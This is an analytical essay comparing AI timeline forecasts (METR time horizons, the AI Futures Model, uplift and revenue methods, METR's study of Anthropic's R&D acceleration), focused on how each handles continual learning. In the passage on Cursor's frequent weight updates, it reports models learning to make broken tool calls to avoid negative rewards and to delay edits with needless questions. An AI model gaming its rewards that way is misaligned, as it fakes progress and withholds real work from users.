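METR's original formula assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption in October on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve:

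log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t)

Each AI has its own ability, α, but all share the same function f, which converts human time into difficulty. A fuller version also allows for random differences between tasks, similarities within a task family and correlation between repeated attempts. Both versions predicted success on unseen task families better than a straight-line version of METR's method.

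The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

Neither version has a term for learning, and each treats an AI's ability as fixed. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts had the same result every time, either all successes or all failures. If each attempt were independent, with the success rate that the simpler method predicts, the share would be about 60%. A model that fails a task once will therefore usually fail it again. People might learn from a first try and do better on the second, but the AI has no opportunity to do so in this test.

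The critique matters most for tasks longer than any in the data. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the roughly straight relationship between task length and difficulty continues beyond 30 hours. If difficulty rose sharply once tasks required months of experience, the horizon would grow more slowly there even if AI ability kept improving at the same rate. If difficulty barely rose over some range of lengths, the horizon would grow faster there. Testing this would require reliable human completion times for longer tasks, and a single timed attempt at a work-year task would take someone a year.

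### If computing power grows more slowly

A slowdown in computing power could also bend the trend. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the horizon, Y, as a function of training compute, C, and the quality of algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

In their model, algorithms improve as companies spend more compute on experiments, though ideas may get harder to find. They noted that the horizon and compute had both grown at steady rates since 2019. Under the model, this implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

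As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, as the theory predicts. But the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and describe the evidence as limited.

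They then used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moved the forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks with 50% success from 2029 to 2033. For 80% success, the delay was longer, at seven years, because more of the growth had to happen after the slowdown.

This model has no term for continual learning either. As in Davidson's model, a breakthrough in it would be part of algorithmic progress, A. Since A grows smoothly with the compute used for experiments, the model can't represent a single missing invention that blocks further progress.

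Recent progress has made the 2033 date look too late. Starting from a working week in November 2026, models need only about two doublings to reach a work-month, so they could do so at 50% success before the projected slowdown had much effect. The slowdown could still delay year-long tasks and more reliable performance. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that research depends on compute and that extra labour, including AI labour, would not speed it up. That assumption now looks doubtful. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR estimates capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI's contribution to research.

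## The AI Futures Model of December 2025

The AI Futures Model combines task-length extrapolation with a feedback loop like the one in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. It uses METR's trend to set how capable an AI must be to replace a company's programmers, then simulates AI research to estimate when a company will have such an AI, called an Automated Coder (AC). In December 2025, the model's forecast for an AC was 2029 with Kokotajlo's settings and late 2030 with Lifland's.

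The model has no parameter for continual learning, but Kokotajlo considered it when turning the model's output into a final forecast. He thought companies might be able to automate AI research without continual learning, and that the automated research would then produce it.

### From a time horizon to an Automated Coder

The first stage ends when AI can do all of a company's coding. The forecaster chooses the 80% time horizon AI would need for this, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with 80% reliability. Kokotajlo chose three years, and Lifland chose about 130. The model converts that horizon into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency (S).

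To make the conversion, the model simulates AI progress with human researchers alone, which gives a level of effective compute for each date in METR's trend. It then extends the trend to the required horizon to find the effective compute needed for AC. In the main simulation, AC arrives when the leading company reaches that level.

METR's own extrapolation is by calendar date, which assumes companies keep increasing compute and staff at the same rate. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said Anthropic's research staff had been growing roughly threefold or faster, a pace it could not sustain into the 2030s. If these inputs grow more slowly, the horizon will too, unless AI's help with research makes up the difference.

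That help begins before AC. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Forecasters fix two points on the curve, one based on their estimate of today's coding uplift and the other at 100% when AC is reached. More automation gives the company more coding labour, but with steeply diminishing returns. A hundred times as many coders working in parallel accomplish about as much as the original coders working ten times faster.

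The model uses the time horizon only to set the requirement for AC, so the meaning of a three-year horizon matters a lot. METR (2026) warns that its tasks can't settle this because they are self-contained, whereas most projects that last months involve other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year job with a manager's usual feedback, or with no feedback. With feedback, it would have to remember and apply the manager's corrections, which is close to continual learning.

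Lifland's required horizon of 130 years seems very long, and Kokotajlo agrees that it is far more than coding needs. One possible justification is that METR's tasks barely test tacit knowledge, the things experienced staff know but never write down. An AI might therefore need a very long horizon on those tasks to manage a much shorter stretch of real work. The required horizon would then indirectly account for the AI's missing experience. But even a large increase in the required horizon may delay the forecast only slightly, because of how the model extends the trend.

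### Why the horizon grows faster than exponentially

The AI Futures Project prefers a superexponential trend, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last. It argues mainly that AI should eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. Such an AI would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches.

Lifland also argues that an AI needs many new skills to get from one-minute to five-minute tasks, but few to get from hundred-year to five-hundred-year projects. An AI that can complete a hundred-year project already plans well and corrects its own mistakes.

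A parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, d, sets how much easier each doubling gets. Suppose that effective compute grows steadily, the 80% horizon is one hour, and the next doubling takes five months. If each doubling then takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take

5 × (1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d) months

If d is exactly 1, they simply take 5 × n months.

| Required 80% horizon | Every doubling takes five months (d = 1) | Each doubling takes 10% less time (d = 0.9) |
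|---|---|---|
| 3 work-years | 63 months | 37 months |
| 130 work-years | 90 months | 43 months |
| Infinite | Never | 50 months |

Raising the required time horizon from three work-years to 130 adds 27 months on the exponential trend but only six on the superexponential one (d = 0.9). On the superexponential trend, requiring a longer horizon to reflect doubts that models with frozen weights can handle long projects would therefore hardly change the date.

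Little evidence supports any particular value of d. Lifland estimated how hard various jumps in task length would be, without looking at what the estimates implied for the forecast, then gave some weight to past data. This gave a 90% probability that growth is superexponential. Lifland also expects AI's success rate to fall less steeply with task length as AI gets better at long tasks, but told AXRP that this didn't seem to be happening yet.

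METR's trend has been steeper since 2024, which could be an early sign of superexponential growth. In December, Kokotajlo leaned towards attributing it instead to companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Companies could not keep expanding it at that pace. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, although nobody expects those trends to be superexponential.

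The infinite-horizon argument for a superexponential trend also depends on the unstated assumption that AIs will eventually learn continually or have a good substitute. People learn a great deal during a project that lasts years, so an AI can't outperform them at such projects without one or the other. The assumption is reasonable for the distant future, but it doesn't show that doublings are getting easier now. The horizon might grow exponentially, or more slowly, until researchers solve continual learning, and then jump.

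Kokotajlo allows for a sudden jump, but argues that if nobody knows when it will come, the probability that it has happened should rise fairly smoothly over time. That is a fair defence of using a smooth curve, but the curve also has to rise at the right speed. If the jump depends on an invention that is probably ten years away, the model's dates are too early.

### Research taste and self-improvement

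The second stage runs from AC to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments a company can run. Multiplying that by research taste gives research effort, R. Leaving out a constant, software efficiency then grows at this rate:

growth rate of S = R ÷ S^β

The parameter β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Faster coding eventually leaves a company short of compute for experiments, and Lifland recalled that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold in the model. Taste matters under this limit because an AI with twice the taste gets twice as much out of each experiment.

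In the third stage, AI does all the research, and progress may speed up further progress. Let M be the number of factors of ten by which taste improves for each tenfold gain in software efficiency. If M is larger than β, better taste alone is enough to make progress accelerate. Lifland's median values were 0.248 for M and 0.315 for β. At those values, a tenfold gain in software efficiency would make taste about 1.8 times better, but research would need about 2.1 times as much effort to keep up the same growth rate, so progress driven by taste alone would slow down. Taste alone was enough to make progress accelerate in 38% of the simulations, and growth in compute can make this stage fast even when taste alone would not.

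In the model, an AI's research taste depends only on effective compute, so an AI that has seen the results of a thousand experiments has no better taste than a copy that has seen none. To estimate how quickly taste improves, the AI Futures Project surveyed people on how much better the best researchers are than typical ones, and measured how quickly AI had moved through the human range in other areas.

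People develop much of their research taste by seeing which experiments work, and that taste goes out of date as research moves into new areas. If AI's taste also depends on experience, the taste of a model with frozen weights would become outdated between retrainings, especially when research is moving fast. SAR is therefore more likely than AC to need continual learning. A sceptic could represent this by lowering M, which would slow everything after AC.

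The model treats general ability even more roughly. It infers the date of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) from ability at AI research, using a conversion that the AI Futures Project calls very rough. It does not separately model how an AI would learn another occupation, so it leaves out the months a new analyst spends learning which of a client's figures are unreliable.

### Continual learning outside the equations

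None of the 33 parameters that METR counts in the model represents continual learning. A breakthrough in continual learning would presumably count as a gain in software efficiency, as in Davidson's model. But it may not be possible to count it that way, because effective compute means the training compute that present-day methods would need to match a given AI. If present-day methods could not match a system that learns on the job with any amount of training compute, that system's effective compute would be undefined.

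When the AI Futures Project announced the model, it listed continual learning, common sense and original thinking as things that current methods might lack. It called such questions very important but left them to each forecaster's intuition.

In explaining his final forecast, Kokotajlo said that most claims about the limits of current methods did not impress him, because AI had overcome one supposed limitation after another for ten years. He found the claims about continual learning and data efficiency especially plausible. He saw some progress on both, but would not have been very surprised if that progress covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level.

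He also thought human-level continual learning might be only a few years away, and has separately suggested 2028. He cited a claim by an Anthropic researcher, probably Sholto Douglas, who, according to Transformer, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. By early December 2026, models were keeping much better notes, but this was well short of what most people would call solving continual learning.

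### Whether AI research can do without it

Kokotajlo thought it quite plausible that much larger versions of current systems, trained on a far wider range of tasks, including much longer ones, could automate all or nearly all AI research. He thought that learning from every deployed copy might make up for their poor data efficiency, and that huge file systems, regular weight updates and quick training on new tasks might make up for their lack of continual learning.

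Pooling experience across copies works well for common problems. If a model needs a thousand times as many examples as a person, but ten thousand copies encounter the same kind of software bug, the model can still learn to fix it ten times sooner. Pooling is harder for rare events, such as full-scale training runs. A company does only a few of these a year, and running more copies of the AI doesn't produce more results to learn from. Earlier in 2026, AI agents were collecting research experience much faster than any person could, yet they were still worse than experienced researchers at carrying a project from start to finish. Collecting experience was clearly not enough, though companies may not have made full use of it.

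File systems suit AI research better than many other jobs because code, results and discussions are already in writing. At 30,000 tokens a day, 15 million tokens would hold 500 days of notes. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that ordinary improvements in memory and long inputs will provide a quite useful form of continual learning over 2026 and 2027. Models also have to pick out the notes that are relevant. According to the same post, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 still brings up notes where they are irrelevant, but Claude does not. Combining many related notes is harder still. Good documentation could give an AI much of what a maintainer knows about a codebase, but probably less of what a senior researcher knows about which ideas are worth trying.

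Cursor releases updated weights every five hours, so regular weight updates are already practical. Training on real users also avoids the errors that come from simulating them, but it rewarded some bad habits. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post, models learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. This problem could be worse in research, where a mistaken result can look like a success for months. An AI company would have one advantage over Cursor because it could train an internal model only on its own work, so lessons about its codebase would not get lost among those from thousands of other customers.

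Training on new tasks requires environments, which are simulated tasks with a way of scoring the result. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that if companies must put so much effort into building these, their models must still lack "the critical core of learning". This effort is good evidence that models don't learn as people do, but it doesn't show that building environments will fail as a workaround. If a company can build an environment and train on it within days, it may not matter that a person would learn the same skill in an afternoon.

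Scoring is a more serious problem. A program can often test code in minutes, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good, and each attempt yields only one result. Companies could train models on shorter projects and hope that the judgement they learn carries over to longer ones.

Substitutes for continual learning look strong enough for coding that the Automated Coder (AC) milestone probably doesn't require it. Whether the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone can be reached without it is much less certain, because research taste depends more on rare results and slow feedback.

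Kokotajlo then argues that once automation has greatly accelerated research, breakthroughs such as continual learning will soon follow. If researchers without AI would need another ten years to solve continual learning, a fivefold research acceleration would cut that to two. The saving would be smaller if the experiments were slow. Checking that a system is still improving after six months of work requires running it through that much work, although an AI that works faster than people would finish sooner. Kokotajlo said he wanted to think more about such limits, since the model treats compute for experiments as the bottleneck.

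The argument would be circular if automating research required continual learning. Kokotajlo avoids this because his argument relies on substitutes for continual learning until research is automated. His view therefore fits "worked around" for AC and SAR, and is closer to "arrives on the way" for later milestones such as TED-AI. If the substitutes worked for coding but not for research taste, AI would still speed up the search for continual learning, but human researchers would have to direct it.

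### How much the adjustments owe to continual learning

Kokotajlo's final forecast put every milestone a year later than the model did, moving AC from 2029 to 2030 and SAR from 2030 to 2031. He wanted to err on the side of caution and was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend. He also had reasons to favor earlier dates, including private information and a feeling that AC could not be more than five years away.

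He gave no separate figure for continual learning. The one-year delay is a net result, so doubts about continual learning could have added more than a year, partly offset by other considerations. But he also doubted that AI research needed continual learning, so a few months seems more likely. Some of the doubt may instead have gone into the tail of his forecast, which included a 6% chance of no artificial general intelligence by 2050.

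Lifland moved the AC forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown limitations in the model and possible data shortages. The previous model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than AC, but Lifland had made a similar adjustment, and the resulting median of 2030 later looked more accurate. Data shortages are related to continual learning, since a system that learned more from each example would need less data. But Lifland didn't cite AI's inability to learn on the job as a reason for the adjustment.

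AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Lifland adjusted TED-AI in the opposite direction, putting it about 1.5 years earlier than the model did, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and the wider economy. If continual learning had been a major reason for the later AC date, it should have delayed TED-AI even more, since TED-AI covers nearly all intellectual work. Any such delay was smaller than the speedup Lifland expected from that automation.

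Other assumptions make a larger difference:

| Change | Milestone | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's overall adjustment | AC | 1 year later |
| Lifland's overall adjustment | AC | About 1.5 years later |
| Exponential trend, with Kokotajlo's other settings | AC | 5 years later |
| Exponential trend with a doubling time of about four months | AC | 1 year later |
| Smaller effect from research automation | Superhuman coder | About 2 years later |
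| Slower growth in compute and staff | Superhuman coder | About 1 year later |
| Including compute for experiments | Superhuman coder | About 1 year later |

The superhuman coder rows compare the new model with the one behind AI 2027, using Lifland's settings. The date moved from January 2027 to December 2031, with about a year of the delay coming from updated parameters and the rest from changes to the model. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely, even though the easiest improvements run out. It also overestimated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding, partly because of a bug.

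Assuming an exponential trend is the closest available test of continual learning. If models lack the kind of learning that would make long tasks progressively easier, d might stay near 1, and Kokotajlo's AC date would move from 2029 to 2034. With the faster doubling time seen since 2024, it would move only to 2030. Both dates assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, so they don't cover a stall.

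METR's simpler model doesn't use time horizons. It has eight parameters, leaves out research taste, and never reaches full automation of AI research. Its median date for 99% automation was still 2032, so a forecast in the early 2030s doesn't depend on the argument about infinite horizons. But this model also assumes that the automated share of research rises smoothly with effective compute. If the last third of the work required learning from experience, neither model would reflect that.

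### The April 2026 revision

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It also moved their medians for TED-AI about 1.5 years earlier. Further revisions followed in August and November.

The starting date of late 2029 is earlier than the 2030 that Kokotajlo gave in December, probably because his December text used round years and his full probability distribution was slightly earlier. The January clarification gives his median for TED-AI as December 2030, and AC has to come before TED-AI, so late 2029 fits that distribution well. The late 2029 date is probably not the model's unadjusted output, because Lifland's starting date of early 2032 is close to his adjusted forecast and more than a year later than the model's. The April revision therefore moved Kokotajlo's AC date by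 about a year and a half.

Most of the change came from faster growth in the time horizon. METR had released version 1.1 of its test, and new models had stayed on the steep trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

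By a rough calculation, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 would alone save about 12 of the roughly 45 months left until late 2029. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, which saves up to six more months. Together, the two changes roughly account for the shift of a year and a half.

Besides the benchmark, the AI Futures Project cited Claude Code's annualised revenue, which had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and the views of some researchers at AI companies, who still expected automated research even sooner than the forecasters did.

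The stated reasons did not include continual learning. The closest was that Kokotajlo shortened the time horizon he thought an AI would need to take over a company's coding. Because of Opus 4.6, he came to think that a one-year horizon on METR's tasks could be enough, which weakens the case that an AI would first need years of experience on the job.

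## The 2026 forecasts based on how much AI speeds up research

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two trends to its forecast of the Automated Coder (AC), which had relied only on task length. It now also extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and how much revenue those companies earn. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help. The forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027.

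None of these calculations has a term for continual learning. The omission is easier to defend than it was for time horizons, because AI's usefulness to programmers already reflects its limitations, including its inability to learn continually. But this defence works only if that inability continues to matter about as much as it does now.

### Why the forecasters looked beyond task length

Lifland and colleagues gave two reasons for the change. Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and that assumption can move the forecast date by years.

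Coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes programmers, is harder to measure than a time horizon, but the level that AC would require is easier to estimate. Kokotajlo put it at 20, while the full model gives 32. Using one figure instead of the other changes the forecast date by only a few months.

In the revenue method, the forecasters relate the leading company's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. They extend that relationship, allowing for some slowdown, and guess how much a company would earn by the time it reached AC. Revenue depends on customers finding AI useful in real work, where a lack of memory would matter. But a company can also earn more by devoting more of its compute to customers, and a tool with no memory between sessions can sell very well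 without replacing any workers.

The group combines all three methods and gives uplift the most weight. The August medians for AC were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, assuming companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But he chose the parameters for all of them, and each extends a smooth trend. If AI lacked an ability that mattered only for the last part of coding, all three methods would give dates that are too early.

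### A forecast with three parameters

The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the extra speed from AI, which is uplift minus 1, grows exponentially:

uplift after t months = 1 + (U − 1) × 2^(t ÷ D)

U is the current uplift, D is the doubling time in months, and the third parameter is the uplift at which AC arrives. Kokotajlo's values are 2, 5 and 20. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028. His actual forecast is earlier, probably because the full model shortens the doublings as AC approaches and includes AI's help with research.

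The evidence for an uplift of 2 is mixed. One METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that the eightfold increase implies an uplift of more than 2 for researchers, but others at METR dispute this.

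The doubling time rests mainly on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If the answers are taken literally, the extra speed doubled every two months. Correcting for Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually strong for its date, lengthens this to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months because researchers he respects thought growth was slower. If staff always exaggerate by the same proportion, the doubling time is still right, but if they exaggerate more each time, it is too short. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and had previously found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

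The variants in this table are illustrations, not forecasts by the AI Futures Project. Each changes one of Kokotajlo's assumptions.

| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's values | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is 4 now | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2 now | 33 | May 2029 |
| AC requires an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling takes 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
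| A tenth of the work stays at human speed | – | Never |

A ten-month doubling time might be realistic if AI has already taken over the coding that requires little experience with a project, and the remaining coding is harder to hand over. A doubling time that long would delay AC by 21 months.

The last row follows from arithmetic. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, a job that used to take ten days still takes at least one, however fast AI does the rest, so uplift can't exceed 10. Even if only a twentieth stays at human speed, the limit is 20.

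### Whether the trend already includes what AI lacks

Defenders of trend extrapolation can reply that AI's weaknesses have been holding uplift down all along, so if uplift has grown quickly anyway, extending the trend already accounts for them. Halstead made this argument about AI's poor judgement of evidence and imperfect alignment, which he thought might become the main obstacle to AC. He also recognized that the argument could fail, because growth in uplift could slow if judgement and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill and AI needs both.

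The same reasoning applies to continual learning. Suppose that a tenth of programmers' work depends on experience that AI can't acquire, and let s be the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. Overall uplift is then

uplift = 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ s)

For uplift to be 2 now, s must be 2.25. If s minus 1 doubles every five months, uplift grows like this:

| Months from August 2026 | Uplift on Kokotajlo's trend | Uplift with a tenth of the work at human speed | Share of programmers' time spent on that tenth |
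|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| 5 | 3 | 2.8 | 28% |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 40% |
| 15 | 9 | 5.5 | 55% |
| 20 | 17 | 7 | 70% |

After five months, the two trends differ by less than the error in any staff survey. After 20 months, uplift is less than half of what the original trend predicts. The missing ability has limited uplift from the start, as argued, but so far has reduced it by only about a tenth. Past growth is therefore weak evidence of how much the ability will matter later.

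The argument is stronger if the lack of continual learning makes AI somewhat worse at everything, or if notes and long inputs keep improving as fast as AI's other abilities, because in either case no fixed block of work would be left over. Tracking what programmers still do themselves would be the best way to find out. If they spend more and more of their time on work that only someone familiar with the project could do, the trend is likely to slow.

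The full model rules out a permanent barrier to automating all coding tasks. The AI Futures Project sets the ceiling of the model's S-shaped automation curve above 100% because it thinks AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. That is reasonable over a long enough period, since researchers will probably solve continual learning at some point. A forecaster can represent a temporary obstacle by giving the curve a long tail, in which AI becomes able to do most tasks much earlier than the last few.

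But the uplift method derives the shape of the curve from current uplift and how fast it is growing. The model then extrapolates when AI will be able to do the last tasks from how quickly it is taking over today's tasks. Someone who thinks the last tasks need continual learning would reject this inference.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The November forecasts depend heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study measures how much AI progress as a whole has sped up, which is less than the speed-up of individual workers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount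 and AI use.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The score had been rising by about 15 points a year, but since October 2025 it has risen by about 29 points a year, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article. That is about 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

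METR guessed that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. In the interviews, one researcher said that coding an idea and getting the experiment running used to take a day or two, and that they now try more ideas. Others have AI monitor experiments or make measurements that used to take too much effort, and some give it ten ideas at once to build and test.

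Readers can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The public version shows the trend in internal scores but leaves out the estimates of algorithmic progress and important figures on research inputs. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't tell how closely METR looked at learning from experience.

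The redactions can change how results appear. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

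### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute for experiments, which AI labour doesn't supply. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold speed-up.

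Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks these figures are far too high. The twelvefold figure came from informal Slack polls that staff answered by clicking emoji. By Tadepalli's calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. This probably understates AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already helping.

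METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation, but Tadepalli points out that it didn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. Twice the expected level of experiment compute could by itself make progress about 1.24 times as fast.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor a year later, perhaps because it had only then adopted the same kind of training. If so, the acceleration would be weaker evidence that AI is automating research. That would fit METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, but METR's 80% figure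 is for October 2026, and the evidence behind that figure is mostly secret.

The faster growth in scores is fairly well established. The 80% figure is much less certain, and the revised forecasts depend on both.

### The November forecasts

Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. This roughly matches METR's numbers, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. He had also given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

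All the post's authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They compared several calculations:

| Method | What it extrapolates | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of AI progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
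| Labour uplift | Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | How much more each extra point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | AI improving its own software | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match METR's result | February 2027 |

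Tom Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year, which would put SAR in 2027. It assumes a software-only singularity, in which AI's improvements to its own software keep progress accelerating without more chips. In the December model, better research taste alone was enough to produce one in only 38% of simulations.

For the filtered model, the group kept its existing equations and ranges of parameters but discarded every simulation in which AI's contribution didn't match the 1.7 figure. In the typical simulation that remained, AI's research taste already matched the median researcher's in September 2026. Also requiring an acceleration of only 1.2 in May makes the date later, because it removes many especially fast-growing simulations.

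There is some evidence for such a high level of taste. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. But the models' failure to design useful tests for METR, a task closer to open-ended research, is evidence against it.

Filtering the simulations can correct a parameter that was too pessimistic but can't add a factor missing from the equations. None of the simulations includes an obstacle that appears only when the remaining work depends on long experience, so the ones that survive filtering don't either. Continual learning is also "not represented" in any of the simpler methods.

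The forecasters aren't sure why their earlier model predicted slower progress than occurred, and they call their analysis highly preliminary. The first possible explanation they list involves coding by AI close to the AC level. A lack of continual learning can't explain why progress was faster than expected. At most, AI may have needed continual learning less than the forecasters assumed, or had better substitutes for it.

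Others agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Dwarkesh Patel, who has long emphasised continual learning, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### From checkable research to all white-collar work

METR's results are good evidence that AI can contribute a great deal to research without continual learning, assuming that Anthropic's internal models rely on notes and frozen weights as its released ones do. This supports the view that companies can reach AC by working around the lack of continual learning. It is weaker evidence that they can reach SAR the same way, because in the examples from METR's interviews, people supplied the ideas and AI carried them out. AI could make researchers much faster while still depending on the judgement they had built up over years.

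METR's evidence offers less support for the step from SAR to TED-AI. Tadepalli argues that the AI Futures Model treats this step as one more milestone in AI research, whereas sceptics think it also depends on collecting data in other occupations and learning to do work with no clear measure of success. METR studied neither, so someone who already expected progress to slow at that point has little reason to change their mind.

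Kokotajlo's earlier argument that automated research would soon find the missing methods still applies, but the forecast leaves little time for that research. If SAR arrives in the middle of 2027, even research ten times as fast would make only five years of ordinary progress by the end of the year. Developers would also need time to train a system with the new method and check that it kept learning in real jobs.

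Companies might instead reach TED-AI through workarounds. They could train a model on many accounting records during the three months of preparation that the TED-AI definition allows. But an analyst also has to learn the habits of particular clients, and some of those become clear only when the books close at the end of each month. In six months, an AI would see six month-end closes for each client, the same number as a new employee. Running more copies or thinking faster wouldn't increase that number, so the AI would have to learn a lot from very few examples or have unusually good records from earlier years.

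Research at an AI company suits the workarounds. A similar study of an accounting firm would therefore be better evidence about TED-AI, especially if it followed the same AI long enough to measure whether its work for each client improved.

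## The AI 2027 scenario

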